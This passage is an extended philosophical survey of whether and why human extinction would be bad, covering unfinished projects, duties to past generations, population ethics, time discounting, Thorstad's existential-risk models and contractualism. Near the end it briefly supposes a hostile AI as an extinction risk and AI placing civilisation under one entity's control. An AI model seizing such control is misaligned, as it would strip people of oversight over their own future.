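Knutzen argues that Scheffler's account is incomplete, because if what matters is that later people preserve what we value, human culture might as well never change again. Knutzen develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's 1978 suggestion that, because some of humanity's long-term endeavours aren't complete, it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon.

One argument is that humanity has taken on projects with goals that need many generations of work, and that some of these goals are worth reaching or approaching, not only because doing so would make people better off. Extinction any time soon would prevent that, so it would be bad in this respect even if happy lives added no value.

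Science is Knutzen's main example because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature and can make progress toward that goal. Art seems to have no such goal. Picasso reportedly concluded from the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux that artists had learned nothing in 12,000 years. People can continue making art but can't complete it, so Knutzen says it has perpetuation-value, while science also has progress-value.

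Moral goals can't give humanity a reason to continue. Making sure that everyone has enough to eat may be more important than sending another probe into space, but nobody would go hungry if nobody existed. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to continue.

Knutzen argues that progress matters apart from welfare. Even if scientific discoveries made future people no better off, finding a unified theory of all physical forces would still seem meaningful. Knutzen also imagines a choice between a long future with little cultural development and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the long future contains more total welfare. If welfare were all that mattered, it would be irrational to choose the shorter future, but choosing it doesn't seem irrational.

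Knutzen considers the serious objection that a completed science may look pointless if it benefits nobody. In the same way, it would be pointless for people to form a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space if nobody ever saw it from there and the participants got nothing out of it. Knutzen answers that science is organised around a genuine good, and that people can find meaning in contributing to it. Early scientists share in what later ones achieve, just as every runner in a relay team wins the race although only one crosses the finishing line.

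The relay argument explains why scientists might want successors, but it mostly describes what makes the scientists' own lives meaningful. Knutzen doesn't want to rely on that, because caring about humanity's achievements mainly for the sake of our own contribution would be narcissistic. Without it, the argument rests on the conviction that understanding nature is worth achieving whoever benefits. Many people hold this conviction, and it is coherent, but the argument gives little reason to anyone who doesn't share it. Bennett himself regarded his attitude as a personal preference. It may be easier to justify hoping that humanity continues than asking people to have children for that purpose.

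### Obligations to past generations

In 2020 the philosophers Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argued that extinction could wrong people who are already dead. Fanciullo quotes the core of their argument, which has these steps:

1. Some people in the past made great sacrifices so that later generations would benefit and humanity would do well in the long run.
2. Those sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living.
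3. We wrong the people who made them if we fail to ensure that future generations exist.

If we can wrong the dead, then letting humanity end by having no more children would wrong them, even if nobody alive objected and nobody unborn could complain. Past generations trusted us to continue what they had made sacrifices for.

The problem for Kaczmarek and Beard's argument is that most sacrifices have already achieved their purpose. A soldier who died in 1944 so that children could grow up in freedom succeeded when those children grew up, whether or not anyone is alive in the year 3000. The argument therefore has to rest on people who gave something up for humanity's distant future, and there have been far fewer of them. Even those people may have wanted only that whoever lived later should live well. For example, someone who plants trees to shade future villagers has no complaint if the villagers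 all decide to move away.

It is also doubtful that one generation can impose such an obligation on a later one by making sacrifices the later one never asked for. Knutzen is sceptical of appeals to the past, and holds that past injustice gives us reason to remember it and make amends, but not to perpetuate the species. Of the four accounts, this one seems least able to support a strong reason against the childless end.

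### How much could these reasons weigh?

Fanciullo directs his argument at what he calls additional value views, which hold that humanity's continued existence has some value beyond the goodness of future lives. He includes the views of Frick and of Kaczmarek and Beard, and part of Scheffler's. Knutzen's account raises the same problem because it also adds a value that can conflict with welfare.

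Suppose humanity will either end through childlessness or continue with 100 trillion more lives. If all those lives would be miserable, with no chance of improvement, it would be better for humanity to end. Fanciullo expects defenders of additional value to say the same if every life would be not quite worth living, with a score of −1. They should prefer that humanity continue if every life would be barely worth living, with a score of 1. If we move from the good future to the bad one by changing one life at a time, continuing stops being better than extinction somewhere along the way.

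Suppose the future would contain 100 trillion lives, each with a welfare score of 1 or −1. If only total welfare matters, extinction becomes better than continuing once more than half the lives score −1. Fanciullo thinks that those who give humanity's continued existence additional value have no good place to put this threshold. They could say that continuing stops being better as soon as total welfare falls below zero. Fanciullo replies that the additional value then makes a difference only when the total is exactly zero, so it is hardly worth positing. Or they could set the threshold at some negative total. If humanity's continued existence is worth 10 trillion units, extinction becomes better once more than 55 trillion lives score −1. But nothing seems to justify 10 trillion rather than 9 trillion.

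A third option is to say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit similarly claimed that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they weren't exactly equal either, since one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. Fanciullo accepts that this option is coherent, but there must still be a first future in the series that is worse than extinction, and he sees no principled way to say which one.

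Fanciullo concedes that the additional value may have a definite weight that we don't know, and claims only to have made such views suspect. Defenders can also reply that anyone who believes in more than one kind of value has the same difficulty. Nobody can say exactly how much pain a friendship is worth, yet we don't conclude that friendship matters only for the pleasure it brings. Defenders can add that total welfare looks precise in the example because the scores are given. In practice, someone would have to weigh pleasure, pain, knowledge and love to decide whether a life scores 1 or −1.

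The objection that the additional value would be tiny is also hasty. Humanity's survival might have great additional value if future lives are good enough overall, and none otherwise. To measure this value, we could ask how much people alive today should give up to keep humanity going if the total welfare of future lives would be exactly zero. If only welfare matters, they should give up nothing, but on this conditional view they might have to give up a lot. The view has an odd consequence, though: making one life in 100 trillion slightly worse could eliminate all the additional value. Letting the value decrease gradually would avoid this, but defenders of the view would then have to specify how fast it decreases. Fanciullo's later article, *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), grants that conditional views have advantages over views that treat the value as unconditional, but ends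 by sketching a challenge that conditional views still face.

His simpler alternative also isn't available to everyone. On that view, extinction is bad because happy people would be missing. People who are neutral about creating happy people reject this, so they can't use the theory to avoid an imprecise weighting.

### Whether the reasons run out

Frick's reason for humanity to continue doesn't weaken over time. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, the last generation before the later extinction has as much reason to continue as we do, just as a cathedral doesn't become less worth preserving as it gets older.

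On Scheffler's account, a million more years of humanity is enough for us, because almost nothing we do now depends on people existing after that. But each generation needs successors. People living just before a later extinction may find their activities as empty as people would now if no more children were born, so delaying extinction passes this loss to them without removing it. James Lenman holds that, from an impersonal perspective, the date of extinction makes no difference.

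Knutzen acknowledges that this reason could cease to apply. If humanity finished its valuable projects and took on no others, its extinction would no longer be bad in this respect, nor would it have been before humanity began any such projects. These implications would be strange for a complete theory, but Knutzen offers only one reason among several.

Obligations to the dead would weaken more gradually. In a million years, the benefits of today's sacrifices for the future will have outweighed them many times over, but people may have made new sacrifices by then. A generation could more easily end humanity without wronging its predecessors if those predecessors had done little for posterity.

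### Whether posthumans or machines could satisfy them

Frick asks at the end of his article what the survival of humanity would amount to, but, as Finneron-Burns notes, he gives no positive answer. She observes that people often seem to treat humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of its parts. If that entity is what is worth preserving, it might survive a slow transformation into posthumans, as a nation survives the replacement of all its citizens. Its survival is less clear if machines merely take humanity's place. Someone who wants to preserve a painting isn't satisfied when a better one hangs in its place, so even very admirable machines might not preserve what Frick thinks we have reason to preserve.

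Scheffler considers a new species of nonhuman persons that appears just as humans disappear. He thinks it might offer some consolation, depending on what the newcomers were like and how their history was related to ours. But he doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival, partly because we like to picture a future where we would still feel at home, and he doubts that we would feel at home in theirs. In his later book, he stresses that the chain of generations should continue. Crocker (2021) replies in a blog post that Scheffler's own reasons would still apply even if our causal connection to later beings were very unfamiliar. That is plausible for some projects. A historian might be content with posthuman or artificial readers, but a cancer researcher's work would help only successors who can get cancer.

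Of these reasons, unfinished business is the easiest for successors to take over. Knutzen writes about human beings carrying the baton, but a theory of nature would be just as true if machines discovered it. However, Knutzen suggests that a collective process might be meaningful only if enough participants find it so. In that case, machines without experiences could finish our science without giving its completion the value Knutzen has in mind.

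Kaczmarek and Beard require the beneficiaries of past sacrifices to have lives worth living, which rules out machines without consciousness. Posthumans could qualify, since people who made sacrifices for their descendants are unlikely to have wanted to exclude those who were healthier and cleverer. It is less clear whether conscious machines qualify, because some of the sacrifices were for the future of our species.

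## Whether it matters when humanity ends

Humanity will eventually end, so preventing extinction can only mean postponing it. The stars will go out, and the philosopher Toby Handfield writes in *A good exit* that he knows of no hypothesis about the fate of the universe on which our species could exist forever. An individual's death is usually bad because a longer life would have contained more good, even though nobody could have lived forever. Similarly, we have to compare extinction this century with extinction later and ask what humanity would gain from the delay.

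### Lenman's argument that the date does not matter

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it is hard to find anything that would be gained from an impersonal standpoint, meaning that of an observer who belongs to no generation and cares equally about them all. He imagines a Book of Fate, which records that a catastrophe will one day wipe out humanity and that millions of people will die in pain and terror. The book doesn't give the date. Should we hope that it is a late one? His argument against caring runs roughly as follows:

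1. Humanity will die out at some time, and the people alive then will suffer the harms of being the last generation.
2. Postponing the end spares one generation these harms but passes them to another.
3. From an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter which generation suffers them.
4. Nothing else about a longer history makes it better from that standpoint.
5. So from that standpoint, it doesn't matter when humanity ends.

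The first three steps are plausible if the last generation would be equally large and suffer equally whenever the end came. The fourth needs much more defence. Lenman rejects the comparison between a species that dies out early and a person who dies young, because he denies that a species has a childhood and an old age in the way a person does. Whether we are living in humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how long humanity goes on to last. The comparison would work if history had a goal that it would be tragic to miss, but Lenman thinks few people still believe in one. Knutzen's unfinished science is a more modest goal of this kind. Lenman also argues that for the world to be richer for having humans in it, they must exist at some time, but need not exist for as long as possible.

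Lenman doesn't want us to be indifferent to extinction. He compares the last generation to people who planned to have children and then discover that they can't. Its members would have good reason to be dismayed, because their achievements would be more limited than they had expected. This reason is "generation-centred", since it depends on which generation one belongs to.

Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, accepts Lenman's impersonal claim but thinks that even the generation-centred reason is overrated. Most people can achieve their goals within their lifetimes, and a mail carrier may not want to leave a trace that lasts thousands of years. A writer who does want that has chosen an unrealistic goal even if humanity survives, because future people won't have time to read everything we write. This argument is convincing about the desire for lasting fame but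 less so about cancer research, whose point is to help later patients, whether or not they remember who helped them.

### More lives, or only later ones

The obvious reply to Lenman's fourth step is that a later end means more lives. To see whether length matters apart from that, Handfield compares two possible histories of our species. In one, a population the size of New York's exists for a short time, and in the other, a population the size of Swindon's exists for much longer. We might imagine 8 million people for 1,000 years and 200,000 people for 40,000 years. The same number of people live in both histories, and for every life in one there is an equally good life in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history. He grants that a long life may be better for an individual than a short one with the same achievements, so Haydn may have been luckier than Mozart. But Handfield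 doesn't think this is true of a species.

On the main theories of population ethics, Lenman is right that the date of extinction does not matter in itself. Suppose that the 100 trillion people who would live if humanity lasted a million years all lived within the next 1,000 years instead, spread over many planets, with equally good lives. The total, average and critical-level views would value the two histories equally.

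However, an earlier end normally also means that fewer people ever live. On the total view, the childless end loses 100 trillion good lives, while on a person-affecting view it loses nothing. So Lenman's conclusion follows only if the absence of happy people is no loss, which the Book of Fate doesn't show. When we read the story, we naturally focus on the victims, whose number is the same whenever the catastrophe happens, and overlook everyone who could live before a later one.

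Lenman's defenders could reply that few of us think the world would be better with twice as many people in it today, so it would be odd to want more people spread out through time. But we are reluctant to double today's population mostly because of crowding, and people who live after us don't crowd us, though they may inherit a damaged planet. Someone who would see no value in a second Earth, out of reach and full of happy people, can consistently see no value in a longer future, but anyone who would welcome the second Earth has reason to reject Lenman's fourth step.

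### Handfield on who has reason to delay

Handfield agrees with Lenman that the most powerful reasons to delay extinction belong to particular generations. In his model, generation i has the following well-being if there are n generations in all:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

The private goods pᵢ are those that a generation produces and enjoys itself, such as pleasure and comfort. The shared goods sᵢ(n) are those it gets from later generations that continue its projects. For example, our own lives may be more successful if our descendants maintain just institutions, and may go worse if they destroy the greatest paintings and produce kitsch instead.

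Whenever humanity ends, the last generation would normally have been better off with successors. Those successors would have been last instead, but they couldn't complain that an earlier end would have been better for them, since they would never have existed. These reasons therefore always favour delay. Handfield calls them partial because they have the most force for the generation whose projects are at stake, although he grants that a benevolent outsider would also want those projects to succeed.

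Handfield argues that impartial reasons will eventually favour extinction. He assumes only that it is better for a population to exist if everyone's life is good enough, and worse if everyone's life is bad enough. The Earth will become too hot to live on millions of years before the Sun swells and engulfs it, in about five billion years. People who have moved to other stars will face the same problem later, and eventually there won't be enough usable energy anywhere. At some point, every life still to come would be wretched, so it would be better if nobody else were born.

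People alive at that time could still have a reason to continue, based on partiality towards their own generation. Suppose that each generation is the same size, that the present one has private goods worth 40 per person, and that having successors would give any generation shared goods worth another 20. Every later generation would have private goods worth −30. If the present generation has children, its members score 60 instead of 40, but the children score −30, so the total is lower. The children could then raise their own score from −30 to −10 by having children too. Every generation would have the same reason to add another, though each addition would lower the total further. Handfield expects that people in this position would be partly blind to it, and that it may take great moral courage to recognise that it is time for humanity to end.

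Handfield also considers reasons that have nothing to do with well-being. Suppose that a meteorite is about to kill everyone, and that the contents of the Uffizi Gallery could survive for many years afterwards if one person were kicked hard in the shins. He doubts that saving the art would be worth the kick if nobody will be there to see it. He gives more weight to the idea that humanity should reach the highest achievements it can, but this reason disappears once humanity has passed its peak. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights, and one might say the same about a civilisation in decline.

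Handfield's ranking of the reasons is harder to accept than his prediction about the distant future. For the sake of argument, he adopts an optimistic theory on which good lives make the world better. If that theory is the total view, the impartial reason for delay is now far stronger than the partial one. Even if the prospect of extinction halved the well-being of all 8 billion people alive today, they would lose 320 billion units, while the 100 trillion missing lives would be worth 8,000 trillion. The partial reasons come first only if missing lives count for much less than that. Handfield thinks less optimistic theories deserve more credence than they usually get, but he sets them aside here.

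His argument for an earlier end also applies only when there is no realistic hope of recovery, and nobody alive today is in the situation he describes. He accepts that later generations might flourish even after a nuclear war or a climate disaster, so impartial reasons could still favour survival.

### Whether gains to the present can make up for an earlier end

Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, looks for cases where an early end would be better even though future lives would be good. The philosopher Larry Temkin had imagined a pill that gives everyone a wonderful life of 120 years but leads to human extinction, and thought taking it would be terrible. Da Silva suspects that we would feel differently about a stronger pill. In his thought experiment, the Highest High, an intergalactic salesman offers everyone alive a pill that gives them the highest possible level of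 flourishing but has infertility as a side effect. Everyone agrees to take it, and humanity ends when they die.

If humanity would otherwise last only a few hundred years, taking the pill might well produce more well-being than refusing it. Da Silva argues that it could also do so if humanity would otherwise last for millions of years, provided that the highest possible level of well-being is high enough. How high it must be depends on the population theory. On the total view, each of today's 8 billion people would need a lifetime score of about 1,000,080 to match the late end, which is about 12,500 times the score of a full life. On the average view, any score above 80 would be enough if we leave out the dead, or just over 700 if we include 100 billion dead people with an average score of 30.

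Da Silva concedes that human physiology and psychology probably don't allow gains large enough to offset the loss of millions of years. But he argues that the badness of extinction is finite and comparative, so something could in principle outweigh it. That is true, but it doesn't give a total utilitarian any reason to accept an earlier end in return for benefits that real people could enjoy.

Da Silva's own Weak Batch case raises a further difficulty. The salesman has only a diluted pill, which would give everyone a life as good as the best anyone lives now, but he could bring the full-strength pill to a later generation. Da Silva thinks humanity should refuse the diluted pill, because the present generation has no special standing. By the same reasoning, people who invented the full-strength pill should usually wait until someone had removed its side effect, infertility. An early end is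 the better choice only if the offer will never come again and nobody could ever get the same benefit without becoming infertile.

Da Silva also points out that the death of the last person on Earth doesn't seem worse than the death of the second-to-last, and takes this to support his view that extinction isn't always bad. But if neither of them could have had children, future generations were already impossible while both were alive, so the last death doesn't prevent any. We can agree that the last death is no worse than the one before it and still think that losing those generations was a catastrophe.

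### Whether we should end sooner for the sake of other species

Da Silva weighs future people against people alive today, while Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, weighs humanity against other living things. Advocates of Mars colonies often assume that we should make our species last as long as possible. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green argues that rejecting this view on moral grounds is incoherent, because without humans there would be no ethics in the universe.

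Stoner replies with the story of Bea, an explorer stranded on a distant planet. The planet is home to gentle, intelligent creatures that resemble rock lobsters. They share their sand paintings with her, but they have no concept of moral obligation. Bea discovers that her brain waves are killing almost everything on the planet. If she stays alive, thousands of species will die out within ten years, including the creatures she has befriended. She can find no technical solution, so she stops eating and dies.

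Stoner defends a modest thesis and an ambitious one. The modest thesis is that preferring an earlier extinction is not incoherent and need not express hatred of humanity. In Stoner's example, Bea, the only moral agent on her planet, gives up her life for things she values. She can't tell whether any humans are left on Earth, because Stoner has cut her off from all communication. Even if she knew she was the last human, dying for other creatures would be no more incoherent than a soldier dying for friends. The modest thesis seems right, because valuing ethics doesn't commit anyone to keeping ethical beings in existence regardless of what else would be lost.

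The ambitious thesis is that we should in fact prefer an earlier extinction. Stoner argues that our position on Earth resembles Bea's on her planet, because we destroy ecosystems and species that we value, we don't do it out of malice, and we will probably continue. He notes that humans seem to have wiped out large animals wherever they arrived, long before agriculture. He thinks the argument is stronger in our case because we wouldn't have to starve ourselves to death as Bea did, but could stop having children instead.

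The best objection is that we could live on Earth without doing so much damage. Stoner replies with a version of the story in which Bea could make her brain waves harmless through a demanding change in how she thinks. She must then either change or die. Stoner concludes that we, too, should choose to die out, but that doesn't follow from a duty either to change or to die out. Changing would save both humanity and the other species, so anyone who values both has reason to prefer it. To rule it out, Stoner would have to show that humans will never manage to change, and past failures can't establish that for the next million years.

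The analogy is also imperfect because Bea's death ends one human life, whereas human extinction would prevent trillions of people from being born. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people can ignore this difference, but on the total view it could be decisive. Bea's planet will also recover after she dies, while life on Earth will eventually die out as the Sun gets hotter, unless someone with the necessary technology protects it. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, Richard Pettigrew reaches a conclusion like Stoner's, but he argues from caution about the chance of a miserable future.

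### Giving later lives less weight

One could also deny that a life far in the future counts as much as one today. Economists have ordinary reasons to discount future money, for example that later people may be richer and so need it less. Pure time preference goes further and gives well-being less weight just because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a life t years from now has the weight

1 / 1.01ᵗ

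A life 500 years away has a weight of about 1/145, so saving one person today would be better than saving 140 people in 500 years, even if we were certain to succeed in both cases.

With this discounting, the date of extinction in the example would matter a great deal within the next few centuries and hardly at all after that. If the 100 trillion future lives of the late end are spread evenly over a million years, 100 million people are born each year. Those lives, each discounted from its year of birth, count for only as much as 10 billion lives today, and over 99% of that weight comes from the first 500 years. If we ignore the smaller discount on the remaining years of people now alive, the late end is better than the childless end by 800 billion units. That is 2.5 times the difference between the childless end and sudden killing, compared with about 25,000 times without discounting.

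The standard argument against pure time preference is that dates seem morally irrelevant in themselves. Suffering isn't less bad because it happens far away, and it is hard to see why it should be less bad because it happens later. At the 1% rate, someone who lived 500 years ago should have counted 145 of us as no more important than one of their contemporaries, which few of us would accept. Uncertainty about whether people will exist in 500 years is a good reason to discount benefits to them, but it doesn't give less weight to those who do exist.

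Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference for Wellbeing*, nevertheless argue that our moral concern for future well-being should diminish with time. They appeal to equality, special duties, the fact that future people's existence is contingent, and the overlap between different generations' moral concern. One of their principles is that moral concern should be fairly distributed, given that we can affect the future but not the past. Because of this overlap, someone born in 500 years can benefit from the concern of every generation between now and then, while someone alive today can't be helped by people not yet born. If every generation gave full weight to everyone who came later, the latest people would receive far more concern than the earliest.

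This could be a good reason for us to share the work of providing for distant people with the generations in between. It is a much weaker reason to care less about extinction, because if humanity dies out this century, there will be no later generations to make up for our failure. The appeal to contingent existence fits the case better, but it brings back the dispute about whether missing lives are a loss.

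Mogensen's *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?* makes an argument similar to the appeal to special duties. It holds that a generation may care more about those closely related to it, as parents care more about their own children. Mogensen defends this "discounting for kinship" against Parfit's objections and argues that it works best for decisions that concern the global community as a whole. But this preference is about what a generation owes to whom, so an impartial observer would have no reason to share it. Although it may allow us to spend less on preventing a distant extinction, it doesn't make a later end less valuable from the impersonal standpoint Lenman had in mind.

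### How much time we gain by avoiding extinction now

So far we have assumed that humanity gets a million years if it avoids an early end, but another catastrophe might kill everyone a century later. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad works out what follows if the risk of such catastrophes never goes away. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credits the basic model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

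Suppose that each century has a value of v if humanity survives it, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving the first century, (1 − r)² of surviving the first two, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r gives

(1 − r)V = v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + v(1 − r)⁴ + …

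Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rV = v(1 − r), so

V = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% a century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Suppose we could remove all of this century's risk without affecting later risks. Humanity would be certain to get v this century, and would then face the same prospects as before, which are worth V. The expected value rises from V to v + V, so the gain is v, whatever r is. If we remove only a fraction f of this century's risk, the gain is fv. Halving the risk is therefore worth v/2, half the value of a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

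It seems surprising that the level of risk makes no difference. A higher risk makes our protection more likely to be needed, but it also makes the future we save likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even if we knew that a catastrophe was coming and stopped it, a constant risk of 20% would give humanity an average of only five more centuries, including the one we had just made safe. In the example, that is 50 billion future lives, only a two-thousandth of the 100 trillion in the late end.

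People who think extinction is likely usually see this as a reason to prioritize preventing it. Thorstad's result counts against the version of their argument that relies on the astronomical value of the distant future. Preventing extinction might still be very worthwhile, and he grants that some measures may be cheap enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today.

Assuming that the future gets better doesn't remove the tension. Suppose the value of a century grows steadily, from v for the first to 100v for the hundredth. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 50v if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.5v if it is 20%. Lowering the risk in every century also helps less than one might expect. If every century is worth v, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in all of them is worth five-ninths of v.

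A later fall in risk would change this completely. According to what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which he traces to Carl Sagan, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but will become much safer if it survives the next few centuries. Suppose that the risk is 20% for N centuries and then drops permanently to a low level, at which the expected future is worth S. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

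fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The first part is what we gain during the dangerous period, and is always less than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be enormous. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
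| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on every day of this year. If both would be safe afterwards, the first should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

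Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. If new technology makes the present dangerous, even more powerful technology could make the future worse. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 for the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A colony on Mars might not protect us much against an engineered disease or a hostile AI. Thorstad also thinks political unity would not be enough by itself. If a country with 5% of the world's population came to care about everyone in the world instead of only its own citizens, preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to it. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, it would become less than seven times as important. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for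 example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks.

These doubts are reasonable, but they don't justify ignoring the hypothesis. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v, compared with 0.1v if we were certain the risk would never fall. Almost all of that value comes from the less likely possibility. The value of prevention is therefore modest only if we are very confident that humanity won't become safe soon.

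Thorstad's critics disagree with him mainly about how confident we can be. The post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* explains that even a risk of 0.001% every thousand years leaves less than a 0.005% chance of surviving for a billion years. Another post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very probable or very improbable, given how little we know about what people will do to protect themselves.

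Humanity's end could come much sooner than a billion years from now and still count as late. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, humanity would need an average extinction risk of about one in 14,000 per century. If people eliminated all human-made risks and natural risks stayed at Ord's estimate, the chance of lasting that long would be about 37%. If the risk were a constant 20% per century, humanity would have only a one in 70,000 chance of lasting 5,000 years.

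## Whether it matters how humanity ends

Humanity could end this century, without successors, in several ways. Someone might kill everyone or sterilize everyone against their will, people might freely stop having children, or an accident or natural disaster might kill everyone. On the total view, these endings are almost equally bad because later generations never exist in any of them, and it makes no difference whether a murderer or an asteroid does the killing.

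It matters to most of us whether a person is murdered or dies of natural causes, because only the murderer does something wrong. So we also need to ask which of the ways humanity could end would wrong anyone.

### Who could complain

Finneron-Burns takes her contractualism from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that wrongness depends on which principles people could reasonably reject. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, describe two limits Scanlon puts on the reasons for rejecting a principle. Each reason must be an individual's own, so people can't add their complaints together. People also can't appeal to impersonal values, such as the idea that the universe is better with thinking beings in it.

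These limits determine which of Finneron-Burns's four reasons against extinction count. Pain, early death and psychological trauma happen to particular people, who can object to them. The loss of rational life and civilisation is impersonal, so it counts only where it makes somebody's own life worse. People who would never be born cannot object, because if we follow a principle that allows us not to create a certain person, that person never exists and bears no burden. Finneron-Burns adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself. She also warns that if possible people could object to not being created, even everyday activities might be wrong, since they affect who comes to exist.

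Applied to the five endings, the theory gives these verdicts:

| How humanity ends | Lives cut short? | Is anyone wronged? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Someone makes everyone sterile | No | Yes, those who wanted children or who suffer from the loss |
| People freely stop having children | No | No |
| An accident kills everyone | Yes | Yes, if someone took a risk that the victims could reasonably reject |
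| A natural disaster kills everyone | Yes | Only if someone could have prevented it at a reasonable cost |

Beard and Kaczmarek mention the view that negligence can wrong people even if luck prevents any harm. This would apply to anyone who recklessly risked everybody's lives.

Forced sterilisation is surely wrong, but the contractualist explanation of why seems too narrow. A contractualist can object on behalf of people who wanted children or who despair about the future, but can't also object that the act ended humanity. On this view, sterilising the last 10,000 people on Earth would be about as wrong as sterilising 10,000 people out of 8 billion, apart from the extra despair.

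Beard and Kaczmarek think that contractualists can give possible people a claim. They borrow an idea from Parfit's last paper, that existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. When we don't create a happy person, we leave nobody worse off, but we pass up an outcome that would have been good for someone. Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason to count avoiding burdens as an interest but not receiving benefits. They also suspect Finneron-Burns would agree that we can wrong someone by creating them with a life worse than nothing. If so, what people get from coming into existence can matter morally.

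Finneron-Burns could answer that the miserable person exists and has a complaint, unlike the happy person we don't create. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that nothing they say would force a contractualist to change their view. They also suggest that existing people's claims could take priority over claims to be brought into existence, which reduces the danger that everyday activities would count as wrong.

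Even if possible people have claims, it may be permissible for humanity to end because everyone chooses not to have children. Contractualists don't add up different people's claims, so 100 trillion possible people have no stronger case together than any one of them has alone. For this ending to be wrong, one possible person's claim to exist would have to outweigh someone else's claim not to have a child they don't want.

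### When nobody living objects

If everyone alive were happy not to have children, machines kept the last old people fed and comfortable, and nobody minded belonging to the last generation, human extinction would not be wrong under Scanlon's contractualism. Anyone who disagrees has to say who has been wronged. Of the reasons for humanity to continue that don't depend on future happiness, only obligations to past generations involve people who could be wronged. The value of humanity and the unfinished work of science could make this ending regrettable, but they can't make it wrong under the theory. That may be less of a defect than it seems, since Scanlon meant the theory to cover only what we owe to each other.

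Under contractualism, however, causing human extinction can be wrong even if nobody objects. If someone killed everybody painlessly and without warning, nobody would object, because nobody would know. It would still be wrong, because everybody would have had good reason to reject a principle that allowed it.

### Whose consent would be needed

If humanity ends because everyone chooses not to have children, nobody has to decide on humanity's behalf. Each person decides only whether to have children themselves. Anyone who wants humanity to continue and has a willing partner can have children, and no majority has the authority to stop them. Someone who shares that hope but is too old to have children can only be disappointed. The disappointment is a real burden, but relieving it would require other people to have children they don't want, and their objection to that is stronger.

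Children can't consent to the end of humanity, but they don't need to if they can have children of their own when they grow up. Ending humanity by not having children is voluntary only if the youngest people alive make the same choice twenty or thirty years later, when they have seen what a shrinking society is like. Their parents can't make that choice for them, so giving children Da Silva's pill, which makes people flourish but leaves them infertile, would be wrong even if every adult in the world approved. The freedom of the youngest may mean little, though, if there are only a few thousand of them and most are busy looking after the old. It might then be harder for them to start having children than it was for earlier generations to stop, and they would not be responsible for that.

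The last generation would also face the hardships that the philosopher David Benatar describes in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Nobody younger would be there to grow food, run hospitals or bury the dead. Adults may accept such a future for themselves, but a promise never to have children shouldn't bind someone who later changes their mind. People who agreed at 30 couldn't undo that choice at 80, when they would be too old to have children. The hardship is also unlikely to be equal. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticizes Benatar for considering humans only in the most abstract sense, and that criticism has some force here. People with savings and good care might consent to an ending whose hardships fall mainly on people without either.

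Benatar asks whether people may have a few more children to make the decline easier. He compares a population that stops having children at once with one that continues at about 75% of the replacement rate. The slower decline is easier for people who already exist, but Benatar thinks it harms the new people, because coming into existence is always a harm. If only total harm matters, the extra births are permissible when they reduce it. If there is a duty not to create people, having children for this purpose may be like taking a kidney from an unwilling donor, which is wrong even if the patient would gain more than the donor would lose. Benatar doesn't decide between these views, but he says today's parents can't appeal to either, because the population isn't falling anywhere near fast enough.

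Someone who thinks most lives are good has less reason to worry that creating new children would harm them. But those children might become the last generation themselves, and then their parents would have passed that hardship on to people who never agreed to it.

### Preferring extinction while forbidding killing

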